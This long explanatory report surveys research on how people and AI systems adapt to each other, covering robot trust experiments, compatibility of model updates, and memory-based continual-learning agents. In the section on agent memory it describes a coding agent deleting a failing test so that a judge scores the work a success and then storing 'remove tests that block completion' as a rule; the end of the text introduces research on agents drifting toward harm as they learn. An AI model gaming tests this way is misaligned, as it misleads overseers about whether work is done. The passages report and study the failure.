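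### Why the best-scoring robot lost trust

The robot that never adapted got the best score because the researchers had told it which bottle was better, so it couldn't fail as long as they were right. The participants didn't have that information. They picked a bottle, pushed the joystick toward it, and saw the arm go to the other one for no apparent reason. The score counted only which bottle the arm reached, but participants also answered a questionnaire about whether the robot did the right thing at the right time and whether it was responsive. A robot that ignored the joystick was bound to do badly on responsiveness.

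The instructions may also have affected the ratings. The researchers warned people in both adaptive groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. The paper describes no such warning for the group whose robot never adapted. If that group got none, its lower trust may have come partly from surprise, and a one-sentence explanation might have narrowed the gap.

Unpredictability is a less likely explanation. The robot always went for the bottle the participant hadn't chosen, so after a trial or two she could probably predict what it would do, though she couldn't change it. In this report's terms, the robot's behavior was stable, and its rule was simple enough to be legible, even if the reason for it was hidden. People evidently want some influence over a partner as well as the ability to predict it.

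MIT Lincoln Laboratory had people play the card game Hanabi with each of two partners: an AI model trained to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, and a simple program that followed hand-written rules. Teams scored no better with the AI model, and people disliked playing with it even when the team scored well. They called it unpredictable and unreliable. So people can lose trust in a partner when they can't predict its actions, and also when they can predict them but can't influence them.

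High trust isn't always a good sign either, since the robot with one-way adaptation kept people's trust while helping most of them take the worse bottle in every trial. A designer choosing between the robots by trust ratings alone would have had no reason to prefer the one that led people to the better bottle, while a designer using only the task score would have picked the robot that ignored people. Low trust could matter in practice if people stopped using the robot, but a three-trial experiment with a set task doesn't show whether they would.

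### When people do the adapting

Only two of the 17 people whose robot followed them changed bottles, compared with 12 of the 16 whose robot sometimes led. Eleven of those 12 gave reasons related to the robot's actions. How much people adapt therefore depends partly on whether the machine's behavior gives them a reason to.

Flathmann and McNeese (2022), in *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, studied how people adapt to AI teammates in an experiment with 60 participants that combined numerical measurements with qualitative evidence. They found that participants actively adapted to their AI teammates, even when those teammates changed. They argue that research has concentrated on making AI teammates adapt to people, and that designers should also use people's natural ability to adapt.

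People's ability to adapt is a reason not to make the machine do all the adapting. If a programmer can easily learn that her coding agent needs precise instructions, the agent may not need an elaborate model of how she phrases things. If the agent stays the same while she adjusts, the two also avoid repeatedly adapting to each other's old behavior. But the finding that people adapt doesn't show that adapting is easy or that it leaves them better off. Someone can adjust successfully to a changed teammate and still lose time doing so.

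The effect on people also depends on how the AI changes. In *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence*, Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues (2023) varied how much influence an AI teammate had over the team's shared resources. People's performance could stop improving when the AI's influence grew over time, while a decrease in its influence could encourage them to improve. A highly influential AI teammate could also make the work feel more mentally demanding. An AI teammate that takes on more of a job as it learns may therefore leave people with less reason or opportunity to get better at their part.

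Designers can also let people adjust the machine themselves. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, tried this in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. For each training game, their program randomly set how much extra reward the agent got for putting onions in the pot, putting soup in a dish and delivering it. The agent could observe these settings, so a single neural network learned many styles of play. Participants could then set each action to discouraged, neutral or encouraged, and the agent changed its style to match.

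McDonald and Gonzalez first tested whether their agent was a good partner when people couldn't see the controls. They report that it was an improvement over an agent trained by playing with copies of itself, based on comparisons by 59 people. In a second experiment, people found their AI partner more effective and more enjoyable when they could control its behavior directly.

This approach avoids much of the conflict between adaptation and predictability because the person changes the agent's settings herself, so she knows that it has changed and roughly how. But she can control only the behaviors the designers thought to include, and she has to know which setting would help. People who prefer the worse bottle would presumably choose the wrong setting too.

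### How much evidence there is

In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) reviewed research on people and machines that adapt to each other. They searched three databases for papers published before January 2024 and found 373, including duplicates. After screening, 77 or 82 papers remained (the review gives both totals).

Most of the studies are small. Of the 77 papers in the main count, 15 had fewer than ten participants and 23 reported no sample size, some because they were theoretical. Samples ranged from one person to 200. The average was about 20 in studies from 2002 to 2019 and about 32 in those from 2020 to 2024, but a few large studies raise these averages. Kumar and colleagues judged that only eight papers had a significant sample size.

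There may be fewer separate experiments than papers. Two papers on the same simulated restaurant waiter each list 37 participants, who could be the same people. The review also lists both the table-carrying study, with 69 participants, and the later journal article on the same model, with 170.

Li, Ni and colleagues ran one of the larger studies, *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, which had 104 participants according to the review. They studied pairs playing Team Space Fortress, a cooperative game, because people differ too much for one fixed strategy to suit every teammate. Their agent tries to identify how its partner plays and choose a complementary strategy. The review also lists a study by Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) with 108 participants in a simulated search-and-rescue task.

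Kumar and colleagues count 32 papers that reported better performance and 18 that reported more trust. These counts don't show how large the improvements were or how often researchers looked for an improvement and found none. The measures also vary a lot. One study measured accuracy and efficiency by participants' impressions of the interaction.

The review describes most of the studies as laboratory work and calls for research over longer periods, though it doesn't tabulate how long the studies lasted. Exceptions include a study that put a social robot in family homes for a month, with 32 participants, and one that followed a multi-year project on decision-making in air cargo. The review lists no sample size for the air cargo study.

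This research also provides little evidence about assistants based on language models. Only one paper in the review lists generative AI as its method, and it has no participants. The robot arm had to choose between two bottles, and its estimate of a person's willingness to adapt could take only five values. A language model that keeps notes about a colleague can change its tone, its assumptions, how much it checks and many other things its designers never listed. The robot experiments make it plausible that people would resent such an assistant if it overrode them without explanation, but can't show how people would cope with so many possible changes.

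### What a short session can show

Short experiments are good for isolating the effect of a machine's behavior. In the bottle task, everyone worked with the same arm and bottles, which is strong evidence that the robot's behavior caused the large difference in how many people switched. Short experiments can also show how people react the first time a machine disagrees with them, which matters for products because a person who dislikes an assistant on the first day may stop using it.

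But participants in these experiments have had little time to learn how their partner behaves. In the first experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez, each person played 20 rounds of 45 seconds, or 15 minutes in total. This was split between two agents and five kitchens, leaving 90 seconds with each agent in each kitchen. *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (2024) notes that people often need several days of training to develop good strategies for working alone and together. A novice in a 15-minute session has almost no mental model of the agent for a change to make out of date. A programmer who has worked with the same agent for months would have much more to relearn, so experiments with novices probably understate the harm of changing it.

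Short experiments may also understate the benefits of adaptation. A machine has little chance to learn someone's habits in three trials, and its early mistakes take up much of the session. Over several months, the same mistakes would matter much less, and the machine would have more time to use what it had learned.

Some problems would appear only after long use. Suppose the table-carrying robot keeps its estimate of a user's adaptability from one day to the next. If the user insists on her own way ten times in a row, the robot's estimate of the chance that she will switch next time falls from 50 percent to about 1 percent. The robot then follows her, which ends the disagreements it learns from, so it may never detect that she has later become willing to try the better method.

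## Experiments on what people lose when the machine changes

To measure what people lose when a machine changes, researchers first have to give them time to learn how it behaves. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues did this with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Their example was a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will soon be back in the hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98 percent of the time instead of 95, but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting predictions she should now check.

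### Learning when to trust the AI

The players were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They inspected boxes on an imaginary assembly line with the help of an AI called Marvin. In each round, Marvin labeled a box as defective or not. The player could accept the label or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned her $0.04, and accepting a wrong one cost her $0.16. Computing paid nothing, because it stood for the time she would spend doing the job herself.

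The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so practice couldn't make anyone better at spotting defective boxes. The only thing players could learn was when Marvin was wrong. Its mistakes fell on boxes with a particular combination of visible features, such as blue squares. At first Marvin was right 80 percent of the time. Over 100 rounds, a player who accepted every label would on average earn $3.20 from the 80 correct ones and lose $3.20 on the 20 wrong ones, so players could make money only by learning which boxes to check.

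The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. For one group of players, Marvin made fewer mistakes, but on the same kind of box as before. Another group got a compatible update, meaning Marvin was still right wherever it had been right before. For example, it might go from making mistakes on all blue squares to making them only on small blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, after which Marvin made mistakes on some boxes it used to get right.

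The compatible update improved the team's results. Players who got the incompatible update did worse than players whose Marvin never changed, even though the update made Marvin more accurate. Their results dropped after the update, then leveled off as they learned the new pattern.

The new pattern's added complexity alone can't explain the harm. The pattern involved three features instead of two, and Bansal and colleagues found in related experiments that people learn patterns with fewer features more easily. But players with the compatible update also had to deal with three features, and they did better than players with no update.

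### Why one new mistake can cancel the gain

The payoffs help explain why a more accurate Marvin could leave people worse off. The sums below follow from those payoffs, but Bansal and colleagues did not report them.

A player who knows exactly when Marvin is wrong accepts all its correct labels and computes the rest herself. She earns an average of 0.80 × $0.04 = $0.032 a round before the update and 0.85 × $0.04 = $0.034 after it. The update is therefore worth at most $0.002 a round to her, or $0.15 over the remaining 75 rounds. If she accepts a single wrong label because she hasn't noticed a new kind of mistake, she loses $0.16, which is more than the entire gain.

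A player who has learned nothing and accepts every label gains much more from the update. Her average earnings rise from zero to 0.85 × $0.04 − 0.15 × $0.16 = $0.01 a round, or $0.75 over 75 rounds. This is five times the gain to the expert, who was already avoiding Marvin's mistakes. A developer who looks only at average accuracy is in effect measuring the benefit to the player who has learned nothing.

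An expert who doesn't notice the update goes on computing the blue squares and accepting everything else. If the update is compatible, she still earns $0.032 a round but misses the gain she could have made. If the update is incompatible and all of Marvin's mistakes now fall on boxes she trusts, her average drops to $0.002.

She would presumably notice this soon. If she needed five bad labels to work out the new pattern, she would lose $0.80, and at $0.002 a round she would need 400 rounds to earn that back. The experiment stopped after 75 rounds, so it doesn't rule out that an incompatible update eventually earns back more than it loses, provided the AI then stays the same.

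The size of the penalty matters too. The researchers set the penalty for a wrong label at four times the reward for a right one, to imitate high-stakes decisions. If the penalty had been only $0.04, the expert could have accepted three new mistakes and still come out ahead.

### Measuring compatibility

Few real updates leave a system right everywhere it was right before, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes:

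compatibility score = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

Suppose the old model gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new model gets 85 right, including only 68 of the original 80. The compatibility score is 68/80 = 0.85. The new model makes 15 mistakes, down from 20, but 12 of the 15 are in cases the old model got right.

A score of 0.85 is what chance would produce here. If the new model's mistakes had nothing to do with the old model's, it would be right on about 85 percent of the cases the old model got right, the same as its accuracy overall. So the score has to be well above the new model's accuracy to show that the update protected what users had learned.

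The score also weights every case equally, but a new mistake on a case the doctor always checks does her little harm. Bansal and colleagues therefore define a version of compatibility that covers only the cases a particular person trusts the AI to handle. A developer with thousands of users usually can't track what each one trusts the AI with, so the general score is the practical substitute.

### Training a model to avoid new mistakes

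Training normally tries to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the right answer. The ordinary loss ignores what the previous version did. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

new loss = L + λ × D

Here L is the ordinary loss on a case. D equals L if the old model got that case right, and zero if it didn't. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much compatibility matters. At λ = 2, for example, loss on a case the old model got right counts three times as much as loss on other cases.

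To see how compatible updates are without the penalty, Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and another of the same type on 5,000. They did this with logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and with a small neural network, on three prediction tasks: whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in the hospital. The table gives each model's ranking performance, the probability that it rates a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

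| Method | Task | Performance, old model | Performance, new model | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Repeat offending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Hospital deaths | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Repeat offending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
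| Neural network | Hospital deaths | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every update improved performance, but in the worst case the new model made errors on 60 percent of the cases the old one had gotten right. But a model trained on only 200 examples is crude, so updates to a system already in serious use may be less disruptive.

The researchers then retrained the logistic regression models with various values of λ. They could make the new model somewhat more compatible with little loss in performance, but performance fell faster as they pushed compatibility higher. Training the new model to imitate the old model's probabilities worked less well, because the old model was less accurate and its confidence was often misplaced.

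*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) adapts the penalty to individual users. Its example is a doctor who specializes in moles on the face. An update might raise a program's accuracy from 70 to 90 percent overall but lower it to 60 percent on facial moles. To prevent this, a developer can give extra weight to cases from the doctor's own history.

They tested the idea on stored data, including records of students answering practice questions. On average, personalization improved the tradeoff between compatibility and accuracy by about 20 percent, and for one student by more than 300 percent. Of the ten students in that data set, five gained more than 8 percent and three did slightly worse than with the general penalty. Personalizing for groups, such as people with the same family role, helped much less.

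Martinez and colleagues also shuffled each user's records before splitting them into training and test data, because the method works only if a user's future cases resemble their past ones. That is a strong assumption for students, because they are expected to improve over time.

### Language models lose correct answers too

The same thing happens with language models, which are far larger than the models in these tests. Researchers call it a negative flip when the new model gets a case wrong that the old one got right. The negative flip rate is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one gets wrong, so it equals one minus the compatibility score.

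Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates to models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points. For five of the updates, they counted negative flips (problems the old model solved but the new one failed) on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The old models had solved 43 to 125 of the problems counted, and the new models failed 10 to 17 of those, which was at least 8 percent for each of the five updates. In one problem, n cars drive in each direction along a road and the program has to count the collisions. The old model correctly answered n × n, and the new one answered n(n − 1)/2.

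On multiple-choice questions, the answers lost in an update tended to be ones the old model was unsure about, but on the HumanEval coding benchmark, the old model's confidence predicted the losses little better than chance. Sheng and Lu tested several other warning signs, such as how far the new model's probabilities had moved from the old one's, and none worked for every task and update.

They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of cases back to the old model. This recovers some answers that the new model gets wrong but loses others that only the new model gets right. Of three examples they describe, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on HumanEval, or about three problems. The rates may differ for current assistants, because these are small models from 2023 to 2025 and the researchers turned off extended reasoning in the one model that had it.

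Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, included more recent commercial models. They had language models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. They kept each prompt the same when they changed the model. The effect of replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini depended on the prompt. On a 2019 data set, the share of grades that matched the human ones fell from 56 to 36 percent with one prompt, but rose from 39 to 45 percent with another.

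Models that improved on average also made new errors. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but with the first prompt it misgraded 5.7 percent of the cases that 3.1 had graded correctly. Yu and colleagues ran the related Gemini Flash models three times each and found almost no variation in the averages, so random noise is unlikely to explain the differences between Flash versions.

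A prompt that someone has refined for weeks is partly a written record of their mental model of the AI. It includes only the warnings that one AI model needed, so when the model changes, the prompt can become outdated along with what the person remembers. Neither of these studies had people working alongside the models, so they measure how often correct answers disappear but can't show how quickly people notice or how much the surprise harms their work.

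According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), developers reduce negative flips by training the new model partly to imitate the old one, by combining several models, or by keeping the old model's predictions and choosing between old and new for each case. Running both models costs more, and Sheng and Lu's results suggest that choosing between them is hard. A system can also lose correct answers when its language model stays the same, much as agents lost abilities when their harness grew. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the answers lost when a developer replaces only the search component that finds documents for the model to read.

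### When accuracy matters more than predictability

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008), Gajos, Everitt and colleagues gave 23 people a modified version of Microsoft Word. The screen showed a picture of a button, which the participant had to find and click. Every button stayed in its usual menu, but a separate toolbar in the corner also showed a changing set of eight buttons that might be useful as the person worked.

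The predictable toolbar held the eight buttons the participant had used most recently, and the random toolbar changed its contents at random. The random toolbar stood in for a complex algorithm that users can't understand. The researchers arranged the sequence of buttons so that each toolbar contained the one the participant needed either 50 or 70 percent of the time. Every participant tried all four combinations of toolbar and hit rate, clicking 60 buttons with each.

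| Toolbar | Time to finish | How often people used the toolbar when it held the right button | Feeling of control (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 seconds | 69% | 3.19 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 seconds | 89% | 4.27 |
| Predictable, 50% accurate | 199 seconds | 73% | 4.41 |
| Predictable, 70% accurate | 177 seconds | 84% | 5.05 |

The more accurate toolbars saved people about 20 seconds, or 10 percent, and people used them more. Predictability had no significant effect on speed or use. Both accuracy and predictability made people feel more in control. When Gajos and colleagues compared the accurate random toolbar with the less accurate predictable one, people worked faster with the random one and found it more useful and less frustrating.

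Mistakes did less harm with the toolbar than in the box game, which explains much of the difference in results. When the toolbar didn't contain the right button, the participant wasted a glance and then found the button in its usual menu. In the box game, a wrong label wiped out the earnings from four right ones. More accuracy is an obvious benefit when mistakes do little harm, because people lose little by failing to foresee them.

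Participants could also see the toolbar's mistakes before acting on them. They could check whether the button was there, so they didn't need to predict anything. On average, they estimated the toolbars' accuracy at 50.0 and 69.0 percent, which is almost exactly right. A player in the box game found out that Marvin was wrong only after she had accepted the label and lost the money. A mental model is most valuable in that situation because it's her only protection.

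The experiments also tested different parts of predictability. Gajos and colleagues varied legibility, or whether people could understand the rule behind a toolbar. Most participants could describe the predictable toolbar's rule, but neither toolbar was stable, because the contents of both kept changing. Participants also spent at most five minutes with each toolbar, so they had little chance to form a habit that a change could break. Bansal and colleagues varied stability by changing a pattern that players had already learned.

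The toolbar experiment gave people a good deal of stability, since the ordinary menus never moved and the part that changed had its own clearly marked place. So it doesn't show that people can do without stability. Designers of other assistants could copy this layout. A coding agent might show suggestions based on what it learned last night in a separate panel and leave the commands the programmer already relies on unchanged.

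Predictability may also have had a small practical benefit that didn't show up in the timings, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only 16 participants. The researchers tracked their eyes, and they looked at the toolbar in vain 34 percent of the time when it was predictable and 41 percent when it was random.

### Experienced people have more to lose

A new partner that behaves unlike the ones a person is used to can make her knowledge useless, even if that partner never changes. The Hanabi experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggests that this bothers experienced people most. In Hanabi, two players build five stacks of cards in order. Each can see the other's cards but not her own, and they can exchange only a limited number of simple hints. Good players infer a lot from a hint because they know why a sensible partner would give it.

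In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, the rule-based SmartBot and the trained Other-Play, without telling them which was which. The paper doesn't describe either agent learning during the experiment.

The ten less experienced players rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally on questions such as whether the team had good teamwork, but the 19 experienced players rated Other-Play far lower. Some of the experienced players became so frustrated when it ignored their hints that they stopped trying to cooperate. Three people reached 24 of a possible 25 points with Other-Play, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 57 points in total with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot.

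Siu and colleagues suggest that experts normally save effort by recognizing familiar situations, and that they lose this advantage with a partner they can't predict. This is plausible and matches what happened to players who had learned Marvin's old mistakes, but the evidence for an actual loss in performance is weak because scores with the two agents did not differ significantly. They point out that experience went with higher scores only with SmartBot, but the correlations were 0.25 for SmartBot and 0.19 for Other-Play, which are too close to support much of a conclusion. The questions meant to measure predictability also asked whether the agent was reliable, which people could answer without considering whether they could predict its moves.

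The novices rated the agents about equally, so a company that tests an update only on new users could easily miss a problem that its long-standing users will complain about.

### Can people be taught the new behavior?

Some of the written rules discussed later recommend that companies explain each change to their users. Bansal and colleagues thought this would help but doubted that it would be enough. Updates may come too often for busy experts to be retrained each time, a single update can change a model's mistakes in many unrelated places, and developers often can't summarize those changes in a form people understand.

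*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) tested how well explanation works when the machine is easy to explain. Sixty people each flew a simulated aircraft alongside another controlled by an AI agent, and the pair had to identify targets and the weapons some of them carried. The agent followed fixed rules and didn't learn. Before four rounds of four minutes each, one group read a six-page description of the agent, another practiced with it for a round, and a third got only basic instructions.

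Getting close enough to identify a weapon could damage an aircraft, and the agent's aircraft was tougher. People who had read the description and people who had practiced both gave the agent the dangerous work sooner. The third group moved toward the same strategy in later rounds, so preparation saved people some time in finding a good way to work with the agent.

The three groups had nearly identical average scores of 1,287, 1,295 and 1,275 points. At the end, Bowers and colleagues asked three questions about what the agent would do in a particular situation. The readers and the people who had practiced got about 1.85 right on average, and the third group got 1.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If each question had two possible answers, as the published example does, someone who guessed would also get 1.5 on average.

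People who read the description understood more about how the agent made decisions, but eight of the 20 said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. They also tended to settle on a cautious strategy that ruled out the highest scores. People who had practiced were more willing to let the agent choose its own targets, a setting that some in the other groups avoided because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment once points were at stake. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a written description with guided practice and time to explore.

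Participants mostly wanted to know how the agent made its decisions and what it did better or worse than they did. Most found its exact formulas too complicated to use during the game. A notice that a coding agent "now handles database changes better, but check its date conversions" would probably help more than a technical account of the update. But the developer can't write that notice without knowing where the new mistakes are. Sheng and Lu found that new mistakes in language models are hard to predict, even for someone who can run both versions side by side.

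## Simulated deployments of agents that learn the work

A company can choose when to update its model and announce the change, but an agent that learns from its own tasks may change after any of them without notice. Following such agents and their users for months would be slow and expensive, so researchers mostly simulate the deployment. They give the agent a long series of tasks, let it learn between them, and have a program or a second language model play the user.

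### How an agent learns from its own tasks

Most of these agents learn through agent memory, much as IBM's ALTK Evolve does. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual loop in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. The software records each attempt at a task and receives feedback from an automatic test, a user, or another language model acting as judge. A language model then condenses the record and the feedback into a short memory entry, such as a rule or a worked example.

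When a new task x arrives, the software looks for the entries that resemble it most, M(x), and places them in the model's input beside the task:

y = π([x; M(x)])

Here π is the language model with its weights fixed, and y is the action it takes. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the agent retrieved three entries at each step.

Any step can fail. Suppose a coding agent can't get a test to pass, so it deletes the test and submits the work. If the judge checks only that the remaining tests pass, it scores this as a success. The distilled rule might then be "remove tests that block completion", and the search will retrieve it whenever a test blocks the agent. Each time the agent follows the rule and gets a good score, memory gains another example supporting the rule.

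### MetaClaw: new rules by day, new weights overnight

Some systems also train the model's weights. In *MetaClaw*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one for agents that edit files and run commands on a user's computer.

After enough failed attempts, a language model reads them and writes new rules, which apply from the next task on. In one example, a failure on the second simulated workday led to a rule that the agent must always back up a file before changing it. On day 19, the agent had to update a different file, a project board. With the rule, it made the backup first and got full marks, whereas without the rule it overwrote the file and scored zero.

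The weights change more slowly. A separate model scores the agent's attempts, and reinforcement learning on rented cloud computers uses those scores to adjust a small set of extra weights (the low-rank method described earlier). Switching to the new weights briefly interrupts the agent, so MetaClaw trains only when the user seems to be away: during the sleeping hours she has entered, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in her Google Calendar.

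Changing the rules also makes old training data misleading. For example, an agent got a low score for overwriting a file, but the backup rule has since fixed the problem. Training on that score would push the weights to correct a mistake the agent no longer makes. MetaClaw therefore labels every attempt with the version of the rules in force and discards attempts made under older versions when the rules change. Training also needs a minimum number of attempts, so frequent rule changes may delay it for days until there is enough valid data. The programmer's mental model has the same weakness, since she also formed it by watching the agent work under older rules, and she has no version labels for what she remembers.

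Xia and colleagues tested MetaClaw on 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. The first part has 346 questions over 30 days and gets steadily harder. The second has 588 questions over 14 days and depends more on following house rules, such as a required date format. Some questions are multiple choice, and others require a file, which counts as complete only if it passes every automatic check.

| Model | Learning | Accuracy, part 1 | Complete files, part 1 | Accuracy, part 2 | Complete files, part 2 |
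|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Rules | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Rules | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Rules and weights | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

Written rules helped both models, and the weaker one, Kimi K2.5, gained more accuracy. But in the harder first part, rules alone didn't help Kimi finish more files. It finished more only with weight training, which brought its accuracy close to that of GPT-5.2 without any learning. Weight training slightly lowered Kimi's multiple-choice scores because it shifted the model toward working with files.

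The daily results show how quickly a colleague's knowledge of the agent could go out of date. The second part had 11 file tasks a day. With both kinds of learning, Kimi completed about 9 percent of them on each of the first four days, around 60 percent on days 9 and 10, and all of them on days 12 and 14. A colleague who learned in the first week to check every file would be wasting her time by the end of the second. In the first part, she could keep relying on Kimi after it had become less accurate. Its accuracy with both kinds of learning peaked at nearly 80 percent around day 20, then fell within about a week to roughly the level of the versions that hadn't learned, because the tasks had become too hard.

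These gains came under favorable conditions. Xia and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, and they warn that the size of the gains may not carry over to real work. The agent also got feedback on its previous answer with every new question, which few users would have the patience to give. No person worked alongside the agent, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a user would keep up with changes in the agent.

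### When new lessons damage old abilities

Training a network's weights on new work can cause catastrophic forgetting because the network uses many of the same weights for different jobs. Suppose an office agent handles invoices well and then trains for a month on payroll. Training adjusts the weights to reduce payroll errors, and nothing in the payroll data corrects any changes that make the agent worse at invoices.

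The standard remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, or mixing old examples into the new training. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites experiments in which rehearsal preserved a language model's earlier abilities and removing it brought catastrophic forgetting back. A model can also write its own practice examples. *Agent-Dice*, by Wu, Lou and colleagues, attributes forgetting to a failure to separate knowledge that tasks share from knowledge that conflicts between them. The paper proposes combining weight updates according to how well the updates' directions agree.

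Adding a note to an agent's memory can make it worse at other tasks, even though the other notes aren't erased. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this with an agent that repaired code over 12 rounds, in which the same families of tasks recurred. A rule learned from one family could hurt performance on another. When the agent retrieved only rules from the family it was working on, with everything else held fixed, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816.

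In a further test over 27 randomly ordered series of tasks, an agent with separate memory for each family beat one with a single shared memory by 0.063 and one that never updated its memory by 0.055. So on average, the agent with shared memory did slightly worse than the one that never updated.

Researchers call how well a system learns new lessons its plasticity, and how well it keeps old ones its stability. Generalization is whether the lessons help with tasks it hasn't practiced. Suppose the office agent's score on invoices rises from 50 to 80 percent with practice, which shows plasticity. If it scores 65 on invoices after the month of payroll, it has lost 15 of the 30 points it gained, which shows poor stability. If it then scores 55 on tax forms, which it has never seen, and an untrained copy scores 52, its lessons generalize a little.

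A colleague needs more than stability in this sense. The agent would count as perfectly stable if it still scored 80 percent on invoices after the payroll training, even if it now failed on a different fifth of them. Marvin also began to fail on different cases after an incompatible update in the box game.

### Do current agents improve with experience?

An agent that scores well on a series of tasks may have learned from the early ones, or it may have been good at all of them from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. They then calculate

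gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15/60, or 25 percent of the possible improvement.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. Each contains patterns that a model can't know from training and has to discover. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure column names. Prices for electronics are in cents, while other prices are in dollars. The agent scores higher if it uses fewer exploratory queries, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

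Asawa and colleagues compared dedicated memory systems with the simplest method, which keeps the entire history in the model's context. The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Method | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which shortens the history as it grows | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
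| Notes that the model keeps for itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Entire history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex, a coding agent | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes that the model keeps for itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

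The best system captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that the plain history does better than dedicated memory systems. Most of the comparisons support this, but Mem0 did just as well with GPT-5.4, and the notes did slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The margins of error for the top systems also overlap.

Memory often made agents perform worse. They drew general rules from coincidences and held on to early beliefs after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The researchers also compared gains on the first problem after a change in the environment, when the agent can rely only on older lessons, with gains on later problems. Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes kept old lessons best but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with its entire history adapted but carried almost nothing useful across a change.

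Patel and Amodei disagree about whether a long context can replace learning. Over a short period, these results favor Amodei's view that it can, since keeping the whole record was hard to beat. But each series had only tens of problems, far fewer than an agent would meet in months of work, and Asawa and colleagues tested no system that trained its weights. The best system also gained very little on the software task. This may be because a coding agent can read the codebase, as Amodei observed, or because the agent failed to learn things that would have helped.

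How much memory helps also depends on how much later tasks have in common with earlier ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) included some series of coding, research and reasoning tasks designed so that the agent could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks. In other series, nothing guaranteed that earlier work would be useful. Memory designs differed clearly in how well they took in new lessons on the first kind of series, but hardly differed on the second. On the second kind, and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. A company that tests an agent on unrelated jobs could therefore wrongly conclude that its memory is useless, while one that tests it on closely related jobs could expect too much.

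*ContinualSkillBench* gives agents 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields. It likewise found that working through them in order generally helped, but the size of the benefit varied widely by model and field.

### How learning can make an agent less safe

These benchmarks all measure how much work the agent gets done. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what else changes as it learns. They call it "misevolution" when learning takes an agent in a harmful direction even though nobody has attacked it or deliberately trained it on bad examples. They studied four routes: the agent's model weights, its memory, the tools it collects, and its workflow (the order in which it does things).

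| Route | How the agent changed | What happened | Effect of the remedy they tried |
|---|---|---|---|
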